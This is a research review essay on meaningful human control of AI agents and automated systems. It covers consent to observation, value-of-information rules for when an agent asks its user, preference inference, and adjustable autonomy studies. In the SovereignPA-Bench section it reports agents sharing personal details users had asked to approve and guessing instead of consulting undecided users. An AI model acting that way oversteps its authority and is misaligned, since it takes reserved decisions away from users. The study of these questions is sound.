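Fourteen people tried the full tool, a version that gave notices but no control, and a version with neither. Thirteen preferred the full tool for their own use, and on average they rated it as protecting their information better than either alternative. But their ratings of how willing they were to use each version and how much control they had did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

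Participants found notices that gave them no control more frustrating than the full tool. One said it was "almost better not to tell me anything at all". But constant decisions were tiring, as approval requests are in coding, and one participant said they might as well do the task themselves. Participants could also hide anything the tool had missed by clicking on it, but they seldom did.

*DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pause in an agent that looks up information in phone apps. When the agent reaches a login page or another sensitive screen, the phone vibrates and the user takes over. They can enter the password themselves and hand the task back. The pause limits disclosure to moments when the user is paying attention, but it also brings back some of the effort the agent was meant to save.

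### Choice or resignation

People say they are worried about privacy and then share their data freely, a gap researchers call the "privacy paradox". Most of the studies above can't measure this gap, because participants answered questions about imaginary cars, chargers and agents. People may sound more protective in a survey than they are, since they give up nothing by refusing. They may also agree to a camera that they would come to resent after a month of being watched.

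People who share their data may not have chosen to in any strong sense. Some participants in *PrivWeb* would allow access to anything the task required, while others refused on principle to let an agent control their computer. A few had given up, and one of them didn't care much about the information involved because it had probably "leaked long ago". In a company's usage figures, those who had given up would look as willing as those who allowed whatever the task required.

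To tell whether people are making a choice or have given up, a study could offer the same service with and without observation and vary how much the system collects. People who are making a choice should refuse more often when it collects more, while people who have given up should respond much the same way each time. Many AI products don't offer a version without observation, as the audit described earlier found for human review of users' data.

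Users' resignation to being observed matters for control as well as for privacy. A system that observes someone closely may respond very well to their reasons, and so meet the tracking condition, even if that person never felt able to refuse the observation. Where the law requires observation, as with distraction warnings in new European cars, asking for consent would be almost meaningless, so drivers have to rely on the legal limits on the data.

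### What makes people more willing

A visible benefit is the best-supported reason for users to accept observation. Payment changed people's answers in Luxembourg, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people would delegate somewhat more when they expected to save money. The benefit need not be financial. Across Cai and Xiong's three groups, participants agreed to share data in 81% of the safety and security cases, compared with 58% of the convenience cases.

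That difference also gives some support to stating a narrow purpose for data collection. So does the 2017 survey, in which people were more comfortable with data collection for driving than with later uses of the same data. However, neither study compared a firm promise to use data for one purpose with a vague promise. The features in Cai and Xiong's experiment also differed in the data they collected, so purpose may not explain the whole difference.

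Local processing means analysing data on the user's own device instead of sending it to a company. Some OpenClaw users kept internal material on models that ran on their own machines, and *PrivWeb* describes a tool that detects personal information with a small model on the user's computer. All three versions tested in that paper ran on the same kind of agent, and none sent the detection work elsewhere, so participants' preference for the full tool is only weak evidence about how they view local processing. The small model identified personal information with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, a larger model that would have required sending the pages to an outside company.

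Designers should be wary of treating willingness as the goal. Cai and Xiong's participants became less willing to share safety data when they understood it better, so a company that wanted only their agreement would have had the most success by explaining nothing. Payment raises a similar problem because it is likely to persuade people who need the money before it persuades people who don't mind being observed. Deleting data quickly and storing it only in the car protect drivers whether or not they have thought about data sharing, so there is good reason to require both even without proof that they make anyone more willing.

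## When a question is worth asking, and what can be inferred instead

Answering a question takes effort and being observed costs privacy, so a designer has to decide which information is worth collecting at all. Decision theory has a measure for this. The value of information is how much better the expected result becomes if a system gets an answer before it acts:

value of information = expected result with the answer − best expected result without it

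A system should ask a question only if the value of the information exceeds the burden of asking. That value is how much having the answer would improve the expected result, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An answer that cannot change what the system does therefore has no value.

### A question about a departure time

In an invented example, a charging system estimates from its records that there is an 80% chance a driver will leave at 8:00 and a 20% chance she will leave at 6:00. Delaying charging until electricity is cheap would save €2 if she leaves at 8:00 but cost €12 if she leaves at 6:00, perhaps because she would have to take a taxi.

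| What the system does | Leaves at 8:00 | Leaves at 6:00 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays charging | €2 | −€12 | −€0.80 |
| Charges at once | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Asks, then chooses | €2 | €0 | €1.60 |

Without an answer, the system's best option is to charge immediately, which gains nothing. An honest answer is therefore worth €1.60. If the effort of answering is equivalent to €0.50 for the driver, asking yields a net gain of €1.10.

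That sum doesn't account for who gets the money. If the electricity company keeps most of the saving and the driver gets only a quarter, she can expect €0.40 for €0.50 of effort, so she has no reason to answer. The company would have to give her more than 31% of the saving to make answering worthwhile. It would also help if the system started charging immediately by default when she didn't answer. She could then ignore the question on the days she leaves at 6:00, which would cut her average effort to €0.40, and she would break even.

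Her answer also reveals when her home will be empty. Suppose she would pay €0.30 to keep that to herself. The total cost then rises to €0.80. The question is still worth asking, but she now needs half of the saving to break even. If her privacy cost were above €1.10, the question would not be worth asking even if she kept the whole saving. A company that counts only the seconds spent typing will ask too often.

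Padded answers reduce the value further. If she says 6:00 to be safe on half of the days she leaves at 8:00, the system delays charging on only 40% of days. The value of the information then falls from €1.60 to €0.80, which barely covers her effort and privacy costs. Carelessness in the other direction is more expensive. If she says 8:00 out of habit on one in ten of her early days, she loses an average of €0.24, as much as she would lose by padding 15% of the late ones.

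### Doing nothing, asking or acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to office software. Horvitz's team at Microsoft had built LookOut, a program that worked on top of Outlook's email and calendar. When someone opened a message, LookOut used the message's wording to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

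Horvitz gave each outcome a value, such as opening the calendar for someone who did not want it, and the program picked whichever of these options had the best expected value. This usually produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The charging example has such thresholds too. If *p* is the probability that the driver leaves at 8:00, charging at once is worth 0, asking is worth 2*p* − 0.50, and delaying without asking is worth 2*p* − 12(1 − *p*). Asking is best when *p* is between 0.25 and about 0.96. When *p* is 0.97, the system should delay without asking and accept a small risk of the €12 loss.

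The thresholds depended on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is a bigger nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut needed more confidence before opening one. If the user was in a hurry, failing to help was worse, so it needed less confidence. Users could set the values or the thresholds, and so decide in advance how often the program would interrupt them.

Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. People spent longer reading long messages before they accepted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages. One of Horvitz's design principles was to consider the downside of "potentially bothering a user needlessly".

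### Agents that pay for each question

A program that negotiates for someone needs information about their preferences, but it can't ask about every possible deal. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) proposes an agent that incurs a "user bother cost" for each question.

In one example, an agent is buying software for Alice. It has two offers and could propose a third deal, which the supplier has a 50% chance of accepting. The first offer could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to Alice, the second is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third deal is worth between 0.8 and 0.9. Going without the software is worth 0.2. Each question subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome, and the agent must ask Alice about a deal before it can accept or propose it.

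The agent should ask about the first offer before the second. Both are worth 0.5 on average, but the agent would learn little from an answer about the second, while the first might turn out to be excellent, and if it is poor the agent can move on. If Alice values the first offer at more than 0.325, the agent should take it and stop asking. That threshold is the average value of the third deal, 0.525 after allowing for a refusal, minus 0.2 for the question.

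So Alice could end up with software she values at 0.35 because looking for something better would annoy her more than it was worth. Whether that serves her depends on how accurately 0.2 estimates her annoyance.

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, show that a question can be useful in only a narrow range of cases. In their example, a home energy agent has to choose which of two deals to offer a neighbour first. It knows what the first deal is worth to its owner, but only that the second is worth between 0.5 and 1. It can ask the owner whether the second is worth more than 0.75. A "no" would lower its estimate of that deal to 0.625. If the first deal is worth less than 0.625, the agent will start with the second whatever the owner replies, so the question has no value.

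If the first deal is worth 0.7, a "no" would reverse the order. Suppose the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting either deal. The question is then worth only 0.024 by Baarslag and Kaisers' formula, so the agent should ask only if the bother is less than 2.4% of the value of a perfect deal.

In tests on three standard bargaining problems, with simulated users who always told the truth, the method did better than agents that asked whatever would most reduce their uncertainty about the user. This held at every penalty set for asking a question, and the method asked fewer questions as the penalty rose. When the penalty was below 6% of the best possible result, it also clearly beat an agent that never asked. The comparison is encouraging for privacy, because the successful agent was not designed to build a complete picture of its user. The tests do not show how well the method would work if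 users exaggerated their answers.

Baarslag and Kaisers count a request for access to someone's location as a question too. In *An automated negotiation agent for permission management*, Baarslag, Alper and colleagues apply negotiating agents to such requests because the researchers expect connected devices to make more of them than a person can assess by hand. Some evidence suggests that people like being able to negotiate. In *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty*, Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues (2022) found that users shared personal data 2.5 times more often when they could negotiate, without regretting their decisions more. Negotiating could also be less mentally demanding than responding to a take-it-or-leave-it request. But users can regret only what they know about, and they may never find out how a company used their data.

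### Questions from language-model agents

In *Value of Information* (January 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues adapted the calculation to agents built on language models. Someone who asks for a flight to London may not mention their budget or whether they would accept a stopover, and the agent can then either guess or ask.

In their method, the language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. It then calculates how much the question would improve its final choice and subtracts a penalty for asking. If any question has a positive net value, the model asks the one with the highest and repeats the process. Otherwise, it acts. The questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no because the calculation has to cover every possible answer.

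Dong and colleagues tested an agent on four tasks: guessing an animal from a set of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shopping from a request with details removed. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. A question that raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points therefore adds 0.05 points to the expected score for an animal and 0.5 for a disease. If asking a question deducts 0.1 points, only the question about the disease is worth asking. A simpler rule, such as asking until the model is 90% confident, would treat the two alike.

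The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task and question penalty. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they also tested a wider range of penalties on the animals and diseases together. The table shows the model's points minus the penalties for its questions.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
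|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for each question was 0.20, the best alternative was never to ask. An agent that judged the value of its questions correctly would do at least as well on average, because it would ask only questions whose benefit outweighed the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help, perhaps partly because its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. The method was therefore least reliable when the penalty was highest, which is when a user would most want it to be right.

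No real users answered these questions, and the researchers chose the penalties for asking them. They gave every question in a conversation the same penalty, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. Later answers may also be worse, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Dong and colleagues regard the fixed penalty as a first approximation and say users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to go ahead without an answer.

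Whoever sets the agent's penalty for asking a question decides how often it interrupts its user. A company that profits from the answers has a reason to set the penalty low.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A system can also avoid asking by using people's past behavior to infer what they want. The best argument for this is that it takes no effort from the user. It can also be more accurate than asking, as with the Californian drivers, whose past averages predicted their stays better than their own entries did. If a few months of records raise the estimated probability of an 8:00 departure from 80% to 97%, it is no longer worth asking the driver about it.

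LookOut learned from what its users did. If someone opened their calendar soon after reading a message, it saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling. Users didn't have to label anything, and the program could keep up as their habits changed.

The objection is that users do not control a system when it acts on guesses they never saw. Suppose the charger infers an 8:00 departure from the driver's habits and delays charging, so she finds the battery empty and misses an early train. The charger responded to her usual reasons, which partly meets the tracking condition. But she did not decide anything, did not know that the system was relying on a guess, and had no chance to correct it. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for the empty battery, and the company that chose to act on the guess is a better candidate.

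Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. A driver who charges her car immediately every evening because the menu is tedious leaves the same records as one who dislikes delays. If the system infers that the first driver dislikes delays and stops offering them, it will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

People let human assistants guess for them, and a driver who knowingly switches on automatic prediction has made a decision about how the car should charge. That gives her some control, much as setting limits in advance does, but this control depends on her knowing what the system predicts and what happens when a prediction is wrong.

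### Showing the guess

One reply to the objection is that a system can show its guesses and let the user correct them. LookOut displayed the appointment it had filled in and let the user edit it before saving. If it could not determine the day, it showed the most likely week. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar, so correcting it took less work than starting from nothing.

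The charger could likewise send a message saying that the car will be ready by 8:00, with an option to change the time. On most days the driver would not have to do anything, but the message protects her only if she reads it. In the invented example, she would have to change the time for about four in five of her early departures for the message to work as well as a direct question, even if reading it took no effort. If she changed it for fewer than one in three, charging immediately every night would work better than sending the message.

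An AI agent may hold hundreds of guesses and instructions, which makes them harder to check. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a tool for updating the lists agents keep of a user's goals and preferences. When the user adds something, the tool highlights existing entries that may conflict with it and can suggest changes. For instance, if someone who always wanted aisle seats now asks for a window seat on night flights, the tool should flag the old entry instead of silently keeping or deleting it.

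Twelve people tried this tool and a more automated one, ChatGPT Canvas. Half of them chose to look at the conflicts first, then fix them one at a time, although the tool could have revised the whole list for them. They did not report a significantly higher workload than with Canvas. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference, but the result suggests people may not mind checking an agent's memory if they can see where to look.

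### What people made of an AI's guesses about their values

A driver can easily correct a guess about her departure time because she knows when she is leaving, but a guess about what matters to her in life is harder to correct. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people who chatted casually with an AI companion over several weeks, sending it an average of about 160 messages each. The participants also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 questions about their values, such as how important being wealthy is to them. A language model then answered the same questions for each person, using only the chats.

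On a scale from 1 to 6, the model's answer matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would match about 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time. The chats therefore made the model's predictions better than chance, but not accurate enough to replace the questionnaire. In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own answers.

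Some of the errors occurred because the model assumed that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One man had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another participant had rated being wealthy 5, and the model again chose 2, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. An agent managing his money on that basis might turn down opportunities he would have wanted.

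The questionnaire answers had errors too. One woman realised she had misread some questions, and another thought she had stuck too closely to the middle of the scale. Some participants also felt that the model's scores reflected a difference between what they said and what they did. One had rated caring for nature 5, but the model's score was 2. She thought this was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it.

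The explanations that came with the guesses let participants spot weak evidence, such as the kebab, but they could also be too convincing. After reading why the model had given national security a 2, the man who had rated it 5 began to agree with the model. This is a problem for the idea that showing a guess keeps the user in control, since a user may accept a fluent but mistaken account of their own values instead of correcting it. The man's change was noticeable only because he had already given his own answer.

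Yun and colleagues suggest that explanations should indicate how uncertain they are and which parts of a conversation they are based on. As with other automated advice, asking people for their own view first would probably also help, at least about values that will guide important decisions.

The researchers recruited 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, through personal and professional networks. The participants reviewed the model's guesses in a long interview, with far more care than most people would give a settings page. Seventeen of them were worried about companies using this technology to build profiles of people's values.

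### Agents that ask at the right time

Liu (2026) found in *SovereignPA-Bench* that agents faithful to their users' wishes were not a nuisance, even though an agent could usually stay faithful by asking before every step. Liu tested 17 AI models on booking tasks, such as reserving a flight or a table, through a simulated website designed to steer them towards the site's interests. To succeed, an agent had to make the right booking, share only the personal details the service needed, stay within its authority and report honestly.

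Liu classed a question as necessary if the user had not decided what they wanted, had asked to approve the sharing of a particular detail, or had to approve a high price, and as unnecessary otherwise. The table compares some of the models with simple programs that followed fixed rules.

| Agent | Tasks done correctly | Necessary questions asked | Unnecessary questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
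| Program that asks only when necessary | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 100% | 2.12 |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 82% | 0.03 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 33% | 66% | 2.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 12% | 23% | 2.84 |

Across the 17 models, those that succeeded more often asked fewer unnecessary questions (correlation −0.67). Part of this came from very small models that repeated themselves until they ran out of steps, and the correlation weakened to −0.56 when Liu counted only distinct questions. The more successful models also asked more of the necessary questions, so the results do not support simply telling an agent to ask less. In a separate test, an instruction not to bother the user lowered two models' success rates by 4 percentage points each, and an instruction to ask when unsure did not clearly raise them.

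The most likely explanation is that a more capable model is better both at doing the task and at recognising what information it lacks. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial agents. The simulated user also answered every question correctly and never got tired, which makes the program that always asks look better than it would with real users.

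When a user's notes said the user was undecided and wanted to be consulted, the agents asked in only 46% of cases and often guessed instead. Guessing hardly changed the overall share of correct choices, because the gains when users had dropped a requirement roughly offset the losses when they had kept it. The average can therefore look fine even when some users get bookings they did not want.

The most common breach shows a limit of the value-of-information calculation. In 22% of ordinary booking tasks, agents submitted a detail that the user had asked to approve first. In nearly all these cases, the service needed the detail and the simulated user would have said yes. Asking would not have changed the booking, so a calculation that counts only the booking gives the question no value. But the user had reserved the decision, and an agent that skips the question because it expects a yes takes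 that decision away from the user. Designers can still use the calculation for questions the user has left open.

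## Letting the division of work change during use

A traveller who tells an agent to ask before it shares a phone number has reserved one decision and left the others to the agent. Adjustable autonomy goes further by letting the division of work between person and system change during use, so that the person can make the important decisions and do something else the rest of the time. If it worked well, it could largely satisfy all three views of control. The person would understand and decide at the important moments, the system would respond to human reasons in between, and the deployer would have set the rules for switching beforehand.

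Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the central difficulty as knowing whether and when to transfer control. The person may make a better decision, but interrupting them disrupts their work and they may not answer. Designers have tried several rules for when a system should hand over a decision: when the person's choice is expected to bring a better result, when the system's uncertainty is high, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the system cannot make the decision itself. A system that hands over only when its uncertainty is high will keep a dangerous decision if it is confident but wrong.

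### Who can change the division

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on robots and found that the operator, the system or both may start a change in the division of work. If only the operator can start it, they have to follow the robot closely enough to know when to step in. If the system starts it, the operator doesn't have to watch for that moment but must be available when it comes.

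A system needs a trigger for changing the division of work, such as the task becoming harder, a fault in the robot, bad weather or the operator's state. One study used eye trackers and wristbands to estimate how stressed operators were, which reduced their privacy somewhat.

Designers can also fix the changes in advance by assigning each stage of a task to the person or the machine. The operator then knows when control will shift, and the designer can keep the machine out of stages where the law requires a human. But such a plan adapts badly to surprises. Deciding on changes during the task is more flexible, though it can return control to an operator who is not ready for it.

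In one of the 28 experiments Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, navigation went better when both the operator and the robot could start a change in the division of work than when only the operator could. That experiment took place in a simulation, as did half of those reviewed. Eleven of the 28 used students as operators and five used members of the research team, so there is little evidence about ordinary users.

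### The case for variable autonomy

In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that "variable autonomy", their name for the same idea, can put meaningful human control into practice. Designers have to decide who may take over which task, when and why, and give that person the authority and information to act. When roles are clear, people know their responsibilities beforehand, and an investigator can find out afterwards who should have acted. Transparency lets the person see where they need to step in. Methnani and colleagues conclude that a design with accountability, responsibility and transparency built in meets the tracking and tracing conditions.

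Their example is the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending system came from the bank Goldman Sachs. Some men received much higher credit limits than their wives, even when the wives had better credit scores. Customers who complained were told that an algorithm had decided, and they had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. With variable autonomy, the system would have passed a disputed decision to an employee who could inspect, explain and correct it.

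The example shows that the division of work can change at the request of the person a decision affects, not only the operator. This may not be a benefit of variable autonomy, since an ordinary appeals process with informed staff would have done the same. The argument also shows what an adjustable system needs to work well, but a company may not provide it; a manufacturer can add a "take over" button without telling the user anything useful about when to press it.

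### Less work, less awareness

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested how a team is affected when its agent does more by itself. Twenty-four students each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The partners could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in.

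Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, they directed each of the agent's steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The second level combined some of these steps. At the third, they could tell the agent to find a colour, and it chose where to look. At the highest, they gave a single command and the agent did the rest.

The students' burden fell as autonomy rose, both in their own rankings and in the number of commands they gave. But they also found it harder to tell what the agent was doing and what it would do next. The average time to finish fell up to the third level and then rose slightly, though these differences could be due to chance. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of students had their fastest round at one of the lower three levels, but this is weak evidence, since 75% would be expected to if the level made no difference.

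The errors are stronger evidence. The agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often at the highest level than at any other, and both partners carried blocks of the same colour at once almost only at that level. The agent never made a mistake in its own work. The benefit stopped growing because the partners' tasks depended on each other, and the student no longer knew which block the agent had gone to fetch. 63% of the students said the team performed best at the third level, and 17% chose the highest.

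Johnson and colleagues deliberately limited the agent to reporting finished tasks. The experiment therefore shows the problems caused by raising autonomy without helping the partners coordinate, and a simple message about which block the agent was fetching might have prevented many of them. Nobody had to take over in the middle of a round, but the result is a warning for systems that do switch control, because a person who takes over from a highly autonomous agent starts out knowing the least about its work.

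### Dividing moral decisions in a fire

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied agents that make the less morally sensitive decisions themselves and hand the others to a person. Each of the 72 participants fought two simulated fires, with a different agent each time. The agents scored every decision for moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. One handed over decisions that scored above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. Participants could always take a decision back from the agent or give it one.

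To build the scores, the researchers asked Rotterdam firefighters which features of a fire mattered and had 54 people rate sample situations. They then fitted a formula to each kind of decision. One kind is whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. If the building is hotter than the safety limit and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the formula is

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

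With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47. The less autonomous agent would hand this decision over, while the more autonomous one would make it alone. It would hand over such a rescue only with less than about 29 minutes left, which is under three minutes of real time because the simulation ran ten times faster than a real fire.

Both agents described the situation, the options, the score and who would decide. One group of participants got no further explanation. Another saw how much each feature had added to the score, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

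The less autonomous agent gave people 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous one gave them 19%. Participants considered the less autonomous agent more ethical and sincere, and overruled its division of the work less often. Participants who were shown the consequences took back more decisions, especially the sensitive ones that the more autonomous agent had kept. Showing the list of features had no such effect, so explaining what is at stake seems more useful to a supervisor than explaining how the machine calculates.

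However, participants often failed to take over when they could. The researchers thought a person should make any decision scoring 4.2 or more. When the more autonomous agent kept such a decision, participants took it over only 27% of the time on average. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the agents, although one gave them nearly four times as many decisions as the other. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent and 11 the more autonomous one.

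### Measuring control in a team

Verhagen and colleagues also gave each participant a control score, the lowest of five measures: how much control they felt, how well they knew the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened correctly, and how responsible they felt. Using the lowest makes sense because someone who understands everything but never intervenes is not in control. The average score was 50.6% with the less autonomous agent and 46.9% with the more autonomous one. The type of explanation made no reliable difference.

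Understanding of the agent was most often the weakest of the five components of the score. Low felt control, a measure that included time pressure, limited the score more often with the less autonomous agent, while missed interventions did so more often with the more autonomous one. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The less autonomous agent had already handed over everything that counted as sensitive, so a participant who never touched the controls would have got full marks for intervening correctly.

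Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) kept their measures separate in a study where 21 people without medical training played a doctor assigning scarce hospital beds during a pandemic. Participants first worked alone, then worked in random order with an agent that advised them, one that shared the patients with them, and one that decided about every patient by following rules and values set in advance. The agent that shared the work returned patients with close priority scores to the person. It also alerted the person when it had to give a patient less care than planned because the right beds were full.

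| Measure | What it recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | Whether people felt in control and were content with the decisions | No reliable difference |
| Normative control | Share of decisions that an expert found compatible with ethical guidelines | Highest when person and agent shared the patients |
| Moral control | Whether decisions matched the person's stated values on age, gender, family and profession | Close to zero throughout |

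People felt about as much in control when the agent decided everything as when they shared the work, but sharing produced decisions that followed the guidelines more often. This suggests that people's sense of control is poor evidence of how much control they have.

The other two measures also have problems. The expert judged each patient without considering how many beds were free, so a participant who sensibly saved a bed for a sicker patient could lose marks. Van den Bosch and colleagues think the moral measure failed because a few direct questions did not make people reflect on their values. All participants worked alone in the first round, so practice may explain part of their improvement after it. The sharing and full delegation rounds came in random order, so the advantage of sharing over full delegation cannot be due to practice.

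### Whose judgement makes a decision sensitive

A system can hand over a sensitive decision only if it can detect that the decision is sensitive. Methnani and colleagues list this among the conditions for variable autonomy. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that separating easy cases from hard ones in advance may be harder than it seems.

Verhagen and colleagues' limit of 4.2 was the point at which their raters stopped feeling comfortable with a machine deciding. The researchers acknowledge that no objective standard exists, so their agents responded to the average judgement of 54 raters, which may differ from that of the supervisor or the victim. For instance, the rescue formula subtracts 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Perhaps the raters found the choice clearer in that case, but a supervisor might well want to be asked. None of the formulas includes a victim's age,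 although the simulation had older and younger victims. With adjustable autonomy, whoever writes the rule for handing over still has to decide whose reasons the system should track.

Designers can let users override the rule. Scerri and colleagues worked on a set of office assistants that ran for more than six months at the University of Southern California. Some users always wanted to make certain decisions themselves, so the designers let them set constraints that guaranteed it. Like other limits set in advance, these constraints cover only what the user foresees. To check the other cases, a person could review a random sample of the decisions the system made itself, which would show what is missing from its rule.

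The agent that returned patients with similar scores used a different kind of rule. It only had to detect that the scores barely favoured one patient over another, not identify which patients raised a moral problem. This resembles Kozlovski's suggestion that a system should make no recommendation when the reasons do not settle the choice. But the rule does not help when the scores differ clearly and are wrong.

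### Arriving unprepared

A person who takes over after a quiet period may have lost attention and skill. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns of military control. In one of them, people and machines work as a team and coordinate only when they need to, but the person still has to stay "at the ready". So adjustable autonomy can reduce the user's effort, but some effort remains between decisions.

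Van Diggelen and colleagues judged this pattern not yet feasible because AI systems lacked the skills for teamwork. More capable models may change that, but they will not make a distracted person ready to take over. The researchers also warn that less direct forms of control make it easier for people to evade responsibility.

Designers can try to keep the operator involved throughout, or hand decisions over earlier. In Verhagen and colleagues' rescue formula, lowering the limit from 5.0 to 3.5 means the person gets decisions with up to 59 minutes left instead of 29. The person also has more decisions to make, and participants felt that extra load.

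### The cost of switching

Every hand-over interrupts someone, and others may have to wait for the answer. The office assistants had this problem when a user was late for a meeting, because the assistant did not know whether the user was coming and the user did not always reply. An early version that committed either to waiting for an answer or to acting alone failed badly.

Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan a sequence of steps, including what to do if nobody answers. In an invented example, the assistant loses 10 points for a wrong decision about the meeting, 20 for leaving the meeting undecided, and 1 for asking the user. When it decides alone, it is wrong 30% of the time. The user is always right but replies in time only 60% of the time. If the assistant postpones the meeting, it loses 1 more point and gets a reply in half of the cases where the user had not answered.

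| Plan | Average cost | Assistant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 3.0 | 100% |
| Ask and keep waiting | 9.0 | 0% |
| Ask, then decide alone | 2.2 | 40% |
| Ask, postpone, then decide alone | 2.0 | 20% |

The last plan has the smallest loss and leaves more decisions with the user than the other plans that avoid endless waiting. The assistant still makes one in five of the decisions it had meant to hand over. That is tolerable for a meeting, but where a wrong decision could kill someone, the plan should end with a cautious action, such as slowing the car.

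### Control kept and control offered

Researchers often count how many times control changed hands or how long the system spent at each level of autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues found that different studies treated the same numbers as signs of trust, reliance, efficiency or effectiveness. None of these measures shows whether the right decisions reached a person.

A better measure is the share of decisions needing a person that a person really made. A decision counts only if the person acted in time and knew the relevant facts, and the system carried out their choice. Suppose 100 decisions need a person. The system hands over 80, and the person answers 60 of those in time but knows enough to judge only 45. They also notice and properly decide 5 of the 20 that the system kept. The person has then controlled only 50 of the 100 decisions, although the company could truthfully say that the user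 was able to override every decision and that the system handed over 80% of the important ones.

People other than the designers, including some of those affected, should choose which decisions need a person. If the system's own score defines which decisions are sensitive, the count misses any sensitive decision the system underrates. Verhagen and colleagues' figure of 27% has this limitation, though it otherwise comes closest to such a measure. Testers should also count unnecessary hand-overs, because a system could get a perfect result by handing over every decision and exhausting its user.

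Even a person who answers in time and knows the facts may accept whatever the system suggests. Testers can check for this by repeating a case with one important fact changed, such as whether anyone is still inside the building, and seeing whether the person's decision and the system's action both change.
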